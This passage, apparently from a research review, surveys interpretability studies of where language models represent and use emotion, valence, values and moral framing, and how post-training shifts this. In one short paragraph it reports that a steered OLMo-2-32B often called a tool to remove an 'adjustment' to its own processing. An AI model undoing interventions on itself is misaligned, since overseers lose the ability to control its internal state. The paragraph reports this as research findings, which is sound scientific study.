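total effect = direct effect on the word scores + responses of later layers

Steering at the last layer has only a direct effect on which word the model writes next, and it can influence the rest of the answer only through that word. When steering is applied at layer 18 of 28, nine more layers can act on the change, and attention can carry it to every later word.

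Pushing too early has other disadvantages. An early direction may reflect individual words more than the emotion of a whole text. The push can also be diluted as activations grow. They grow roughly eightfold through OLMo-2 1B, so a push of 12 percent in the first layer amounts to only 1.5 percent of the stream at the end unless later layers amplify it. If dilution were the only factor, the last layer would be the best place to push, so the failure at layer 27 supports the idea that steering depends on later layers responding.

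Wang and colleagues applied the output matrix to the activations at every layer of the Qwen model to find where it selects its output words. The target emotion's word ranked around ten-thousandth through layer 22 and jumped to the top two at layer 23. Steering worked best shortly before this jump. Reading accuracy was nearly at its maximum by then, so the information was already available but the model had not yet turned it into a word.

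They also proposed a formula for the steering effect at layer l:

steering(l) ∝ max(0, probe(l) − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

where probe(l) is the probe's accuracy, L is the last layer, and θ and τ are thresholds. Steering should work if the layer contains enough information about the emotion and enough layers remain. The formula finds the correct peak for Qwen2.5-Omni and misses by one layer for Phi-4. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the team fitted both thresholds separately for each model in order to predict a single number. For MiniCPM, even the best thresholds give layer 10 instead of 19.

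The failure at layer 27 could also be due to the direction used. At the last layer, adding the output matrix's row for "happy" makes that word more likely. The direction tested was instead computed by averaging activations over emotional inputs, so it may represent what the model has just received rather than what it should say. Whether steering works at a late layer can therefore depend on the direction.

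Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding emotion vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly affected its choices only when the vectors were added in the middle layers, which independently supports the role of those layers. Lu and colleagues chose the layer for steering along the Valence-Assent Axis by how well two answer formats agreed, so their success doesn't show that other layers would have worked less well.

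### Acting on an injected valence

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) also steered at the middle layer, such as layer 16 of 32 or layer 32 of 64. Berg and Kaiser chose this layer in advance for every model and steered at no other. The study is still informative about what valence does once it is added to a model.

Berg and Kaiser computed a valence direction from short first-person passages about states such as contentment and dread. They then had a model visit two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each and write a few sentences about every visit. They steered the model along this direction during the visits to one zone, switched the steering off, and asked the model to choose a zone to continue in. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone.

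This could happen simply because steering produced cheerful descriptions, which the model could still read when it chose. In a second experiment, the model therefore wrote all the descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the same text through the model again and steered only while it processed the passages about one zone. When a language model processes text, it stores keys and values for each token at each layer, and later tokens read these through attention. The steered and unsteered runs thus contained identical words but different stored keys and values. The outcome was the difference between two choice margins:

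Δm = [log p(S) − log p(U)] with steering − [log p(S) − log p(U)] without steering

where S is the steered zone and U the other one.

In five of the seven models, this difference rose clearly with the strength and sign of the steering. The effect reversed in all five when they were asked which zone to avoid, so steering didn't merely make one zone's name more prominent. Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow had smaller effects. Most models could still repeat the passages accurately, which makes it less likely that steering had changed what they remembered about the zones. The results were less consistent in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

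The valence seems to attach to the zone rather than to the model's own visit. In three models, steering descriptions of visits by a person called Maya changed the model's choice about as much as steering descriptions of its own visits. Predictions about Sam, who had never visited either zone, also shifted.

In a separate experiment, OLMo-2-32B could call a tool that removed an "adjustment" to its processing. It called the tool on about 35 percent of turns under full negative steering, 7 percent under steering in random directions, and 4 to 5 percent under positive steering. The model could read its own altered text, so the result doesn't separate the effect of that text from the direct effect of the changed activations.

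The fixed-text experiment limits where the hidden information can be. A push after layer 32 of 64 changes the keys and values only in the layers above it, so when the model later chooses, it can retrieve the difference only through attention in the second half of the network. This shows that the later layers are sufficient to store the injected valence and pass it on. It doesn't show that valence from ordinary text takes the same route, or that injecting it at layer 20 or 45 would be less effective. A push at the output of the last layer would certainly fail in this design, because it wouldn't change the stored keys and values.

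### Steering ten values

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, compared layers only by how well probes could read values from them. They trained probes on six open models to recognise ten values, including equality, courage and rest. The training data were explanations of general statements about each value, in which GPT-4o had rated every word for its relevance to that value. Probe accuracy rose through the early layers, usually peaked in the middle and then fell or fluctuated. They then steered each model at layers chosen from these accuracy curves, a practice that Wang and colleagues criticise.

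Steering changed how the models judged specific events. Adding the direction for equality, for instance, made Qwen3-8B more likely to consider an event relevant to equality and choose the action associated with that value. The same steering didn't change judgments about abstract descriptions of equality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may be stable anchors that resist steering.

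A simpler explanation, which the team partly raises, is that the answers about abstract descriptions were already near 0 or 100 percent. If steering adds 1 to the log odds, an answer with a probability of 50 percent rises to 73 percent, while one at 99 percent rises only to 99.6. The team left out such extreme cases for events and decisions but evidently kept them for abstract descriptions, so the contrast may reflect the choice of examples. These directions also measure whether a text involves a value, which is closer to its topic than to a judgment of good or bad.

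The experiment can't show which layer is best for steering, but it is evidence against a strict minimum depth. In Qwen3-8B, the steering layers were 23 to 26 of 36, within or close to the band that Wang and colleagues propose. In Gemma 2 9B, they were layers 8 and 9 of 42, only about a fifth of the way through, and the same pattern of effects appeared, though later layers might have worked better.

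### Choosing between ethical theories

In *Where Paths Split* (2026), Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci steered three chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters toward utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, or deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. They point out that their work concerns the perspective a model reasons from, not whether it judges an act right or wrong.

They first looked for branch points, which are layers where some attention heads carry information about both theories but the units in the following MLP differ between the theories. To favour utilitarianism, they blocked the signal from the shared heads to the units associated only with deontology, and left those heads' signals to other units intact. They then measured how likely each model was to continue "From a" with "utilitarian" rather than "deontological".

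In Llama-2-7B, the utilitarian share was 62 percent without intervention. It rose to 84 percent when the team blocked units to favour utilitarianism and fell to 20 percent when they did so to favour deontology. Yi-1.5-6B responded similarly. In Vicuna-7B, the share fell from 81 to 61 percent when the team tried to make the model more utilitarian, so blocking units does not always shift a model in the intended direction.

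The method changes a limited set of connections, but these are spread over much of the network. The Llama model has shared heads, which carry information about both theories, in every layer from 7 to 31. They are most common in layers 12 to 18, where they make up 14 to 23 of the 32 heads in each layer. These heads were identified with probes, so their concentration in the middle layers is evidence of where the information can be decoded. It doesn't show that blocking those layers alone would produce most of the effect.

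Yuan and colleagues also tested steering at one layer at a time, which does bear on depth. They compared candidate layers on 100 moral dilemmas by how closely the model's preference matched a requested balance between the two theories. The best layer depended on how they had obtained the directions:

| Source of the directions | Llama-2-7B: best layer | Llama-2-7B: average error | Vicuna-7B: best layer | Vicuna-7B: average error |
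|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with one theory's units blocked | 17 of 32 | 10.3 points | 15 of 32 | 9.3 points |
| Prompts that name the theory | 27 of 32 | 9.7 points | 31 of 32 | 16.3 points |

Prompts that name a theory probably produce directions that partly represent its name. Such directions could work well near the output, especially if the test is whether the model writes "utilitarian" as the next word. In the Llama model, layer 27 did about as well with these directions as layer 17 did with the other directions, so the advantage of the middle layers isn't a fixed property of the network.

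## How post-training changes where evaluation is used

Most models that researchers steer have been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or to give answers that people prefer. Post-training could determine which layers use an evaluation. To find out, researchers run the same texts through a base model and its post-trained version and compare the two at the same layer. Both models have the same architecture, tokenizer and pretraining, so any difference should come from post-training.

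Suppose a story has a sympathetic and a condemning version, and δ(l) is the difference between their activations at layer l. If the difference is small, then

change in verdict ≈ g(l) · δ(l)

where g(l) is the direction in which a small push at layer l raises the verdict fastest. The layers before l produce δ(l), and the layers after l largely determine g(l). Post-training can therefore strengthen δ(l), make it form at a different depth, or change g(l), so that later layers respond to a difference they used to ignore. A probe detects only δ(l).

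### Moral framing in Gemma

Konrad and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers. They described 100 events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* in sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions, and asked each model whether the actions were justified. They measured the verdict as the model's score for "Yes" as the next token minus its score for "No".

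In the tuned model, this verdict was on average 12.18 points higher for the sympathetic version than for the condemning one, and higher for 83 of the 100 events. In the base model, the average difference was 0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.16. Yet probes could tell the two versions apart at every layer of both models with at least 0.85 accuracy, reaching 0.92 in the base model and 0.97 in the tuned one. Accuracy was already high in the first layers, so the probes may be detecting vocabulary rather than a moral assessment.

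To test whether the framing difference points toward a verdict, the team measured the angle between two directions:

ρ(l) = cos(δ(l), u(Yes) − u(No))

Here δ(l) is the average difference between the sympathetic and condemning versions at the last token, and u(Yes) and u(No) are the output matrix's rows for the two words. In the base model, ρ stayed within about 0.05 of zero at every layer. In the tuned model, ρ was below 0.05 up to layer 22, rose to 0.307 at layer 25, which was 8.4 times the base model's value at that layer, and then fell.

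This ratio is imprecise because the base model's cosine, about 0.037, is hard to distinguish from zero, and dividing by it could produce almost any large ratio. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, and in the tuned model the framing direction's cosine with unrelated word pairs such as "north" and "south" reached 0.05. The increase from 0.04 to 0.31, or from an angle of 88 degrees to 72, is a better summary.

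### From framing to answer

The cosine ρ compares the framing difference with the final output directions rather than with g(l), so it can miss information that later layers still have to convert into a verdict. At layer 20 of the tuned model, ρ was close to zero, but copying the last token's activations at that layer from the condemning version into the sympathetic run reproduced 89 percent of the normal difference between the verdicts. Copying in the other direction reproduced 52 percent.

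The team also removed various directions from the tuned model's activations. The table shows how much of the average difference in verdict disappeared.

| Layer | "Yes" minus "No" | Four main framing directions | The same four without their "Yes" minus "No" part | Largest effect of 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| 25 | 65% | 99% | 82% | 5% |
| 28 | 81% | 94% | 52% | 29% |

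At layer 20, the framing affects the verdict through directions mostly unrelated to "Yes" and "No". By layer 28, much of the effect runs through the answer direction. Attention heads around layers 23 to 25 do a large part of this conversion. When the team replaced the outputs of ten such heads with their averages, the difference in verdict fell by 59 percent, while replacing ten random heads had no clear effect. The peak at layer 25 therefore marks where the framing is converted into an answer, at least five layers after the model starts using it.

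The framing direction was also much less aligned with "right" versus "wrong" (a peak of 0.09) or "justified" versus "unjustified" (0.07) than with "Yes" versus "No" (0.31), so tuning may have mainly connected the framing to the expected answer word. But the connection doesn't seem to extend to all praise and criticism. For positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather, alignment was only 0.02 at layer 25 and peaked at 0.14 at layer 32.

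### Do base models ignore moral content?

A base model that is bad at answering questions may give "Yes" and "No" similar scores regardless of the text. It could still use the framing for other predictions, such as whether other characters will forgive the culprit. Adding a question with an obvious answer, such as whether the story mentions a door, would show whether the base model's "Yes" and "No" scores depend on the text at all.

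Konrad and colleagues also warn that a standard way of loading Gemma 3 can silently fill the output matrix with random numbers, which would make the alignment look like noise at every layer. They used their own loader to avoid this. Since the base model's result looks just like what this error would produce, it would be worth checking that the loaded model predicts ordinary text well.

Some of the story pairs also differ in more than framing. In the sympathetic version of one scene, a servant gives his life to hold a door shut. The condemning version is about the people who used his damaged mind as a tool and left him there. A reader could approve of his sacrifice and condemn their treatment of him without being swayed by tone. In ten events with matched style, length and emotional vocabulary, the tuned model's verdicts still differed by 10.78 points, so loaded words alone don't explain the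 effect.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* gives a reason to doubt that base models generally ignore moral content. Its prompts were sentences to complete, which suit a base model better than questions. Every model, base or tuned, had attention heads with large effects on the moral pairs. Tuning left the relative importance of the heads largely unchanged in this task. Liga and colleagues calculated each head's share of the total effect, and these shares correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 between a base model and its tuned version.

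Konrad and colleagues found a difference between sympathetic and condemning versions in ten tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, but they compared only Gemma-3-4B with its base model. The other nine results show that tuned models use the framing, but don't establish whether tuning made them do so. Base models for several of these are public, so the missing comparisons would be easy to run.

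### Stronger in some families, weaker in others

Yu and colleagues compared seven pairs of base and tuned models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, using their directions for the five moral foundations. All five foundations were separable in every base model, each at its best layer, though sometimes only weakly. These distinctions therefore don't depend on post-training, which fits the finding that moral sentences become readable early in pretraining.

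The team then measured how separation changed at the base model's best layer. Separation for care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and separation for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, separation fell for all five foundations, by between 0.09 and 0.34. It changed less in the larger Qwen models, where it mostly fell, and hardly changed in Llama-3.1-70B.

Comparing the models at the base model's best layer favours the base model. That layer is partly best by chance, and a tuned model whose peak has moved will look weaker there. The increases in Llama and Mistral are more convincing than the decreases in Qwen because they go against this bias. But the Qwen2.5 models' own peaks also tended to be lower or no higher after tuning, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain the whole decrease.

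Tuning also made the directions more consistent in Llama. The share of layers with a reversed order fell from 33 to 4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 25 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-70B. Small changes may account for part of this drop, because a layer counts as reversed even if the difference between the two groups is only slightly below zero. A rise from −0.01 to 0.01 would remove a reversal without making the foundation much easier to read.

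The steering results suggest that later layers changed as well. The table compares how strongly the questionnaire scores responded to pushes of the same relative size, and gives the depth of the layer used to check for side effects.

| Pair | Response to steering after tuning | Steering depth, base | Steering depth, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rose from 0.41 to 1.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
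| Mistral-7B | Rose from 0.13 to 2.62 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fell by a factor of about 2 to 4 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fell by a factor of about 2 to 4 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

In three of the four pairs, the preferred layer moved earlier. This could be a real change in depth, but the maximum of a nearly flat curve can fall almost anywhere. Activations are also smaller in early layers, so a push of 10 percent at layer 3 of Qwen2.5-7B is smaller in absolute terms than one at layer 18. If the layers used for the questionnaire results also moved earlier, weaker pushes would explain part of Qwen's weaker response. Mistral responded more strongly, even though its pushes would have been weaker too.

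Steering also changed the base models' answers, though sometimes weakly. A moral direction can therefore affect the answer through their later layers, but this doesn't show that it normally does.

### One preference layer or many

Post-training often includes preference tuning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, traced its effect to a single layer in the middle of Llama-3.2-1B. The experiment used 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, Chaudhury calculated

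margin = log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)

and copied activations from the tuned model into the base model, one layer at a time. Copying activations from the middle layers increased the margin, while early and late layers had little effect. Chaudhury then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, to predict this effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 of 16 kept a nonzero coefficient.

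The coefficient is −0.18, so a larger change at layer 8 goes with a smaller gain. This is hard to reconcile with the change at this layer producing the preference. LASSO also tends to keep only one of several strongly correlated predictors, and activation distances at neighbouring layers are probably correlated. Copying activations at layer 9 had a large effect even though its coefficient is zero.

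The weak effect of patching late layers is also puzzling. If Chaudhury copied the activations of every token, the patched model would combine the tuned model's lower layers with the base model's upper ones, so a patch after the last layer should reproduce nearly all of the tuned model's preference. A weak effect there would mean either that the patch covered only some tokens or that the tuned model's margin was hardly larger than the base model's. Copying base activations into the tuned model changed little, which counts against a bottleneck at one layer. The tuned model had also been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate preference tuning.

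Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained each of three instruction-following models with six preference-tuning algorithms. PPO and GRPO reward the better of the model's own new answers, while DPO, SimPO and ORPO learn from existing pairs of answers. KTO learns from single answers labelled as desirable or undesirable. The researchers then used a linear probe at every layer to identify the preferred answer from the difference between two answers' activations. The table gives the layer where the probe was most accurate, with its accuracy in brackets.

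| Further training | SmolLM3-3B (36 layers) | Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | Qwen3-4B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 (77%) | 11 (84%) | 24 (89%) |
| PPO | 18 (77%) | 11 (85%) | 22 (89%) |
| SimPO | 18 (77%) | 11 (85%) | 24 (89%) |
| DPO | 18 (77%) | 13 (80%) | 20 (85%) |
| ORPO | 18 (77%) | 25 (79%) | 22 (85%) |
| GRPO | 19 (82%) | 13 (95%) | 20 (95%) |
| KTO | 22 (92%) | 24 (96%) | 25 (97%) |

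The large shifts in Llama's peak layer may be weak evidence about depth. The accuracy curves have two humps, one on each side of the middle, so a small change in their heights can move the peak from layer 11 to layer 25. The dataset version also varied by algorithm, in both training and probing, which may partly explain KTO's high accuracy. But this can't explain every difference, since DPO and SimPO used the same version and still had different results.

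Higher probe accuracy didn't produce better answers. In Llama, KTO raised probe accuracy by about 11 points, but the model's average score on a conversation test stayed at 6.3 out of 10. DPO lowered probe accuracy, but the score rose slightly to 6.45.

The two studies agree only loosely. Both find preference information around the middle layers of some Llama models, whereas in reward models it was best read from the last layer. But Sinha and colleagues find this information across a broad range of layers, peaking at a depth that depends on the model and the algorithm, which doesn't support a single preference layer. They also didn't intervene on activations, so their results can't confirm or refute Chaudhury's causal claim.

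### Depth, strength or reading

Post-training doesn't move evaluative concepts in any consistent direction. In the largest Gemma 2 models, the typical emotion word becomes readable at the same layer before and after tuning. Hollowell found that tuning changed none of the planned measures at the main layer by more than the noise. The earlier steering layers in Mistral and Qwen are the best evidence for a shift, but they are too few and too sensitive to the choice of measure to establish a rule.

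The change in strength after tuning varies by model family, for emotion as well as morality. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning made emotion vectors much easier to separate in Llama 3.2 3B, slightly easier in Llama 3.1 8B and no easier in Mistral 7B. These changes appeared when the vectors came from text the model generated. Vectors from text it only read were of similar quality in all the models.

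Evidence from non-moral judgments also supports the idea that post-training changes how a model uses information it already represents. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied six base models and their post-trained versions. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, even when the statements contained negations. Several base models failed to use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected the problem. But when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers less sensitive to the difference on average.

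Post-training can also weaken the use of a concept. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how Llama 3 models represent relations such as a panther being a mammal. Probe accuracy was only 0.04 to 0.05 lower in the tuned versions, but a measure of the concept's causal effect on the next word was 0.07 to 0.10 lower.

Post-training can change how a model reads text well before the last layers. Laubrock used model stitching, which combines the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another. The weights responsible for the change were in the early layers for authorship and in the middle layers for negated statements. From about the middle of the network onward, the tokens after the text, such as those of the question, carried the change, rather than the tokens of the text itself. Post-training had mainly changed how these later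 tokens gathered information from the text, although in some models the representation of the text also contributed at earlier layers.

Stitching could test the same explanation for Gemma-3-4B by joining the base model's layers up to layer 20 to the tuned model's remaining layers. If the verdict then depended on the framing, the base model's layers would already supply a usable difference, and the tuned upper layers would turn it into an answer. A failure would be harder to interpret, because post-training might have changed what the lower layers represent, how the question's tokens collect that information, or only the format the upper layers expect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that a direction for truthfulness transfers well from base to post-trained models but a direction for refusing requests transfers poorly, so the two halves may be compatible for some judgments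 and not for others.
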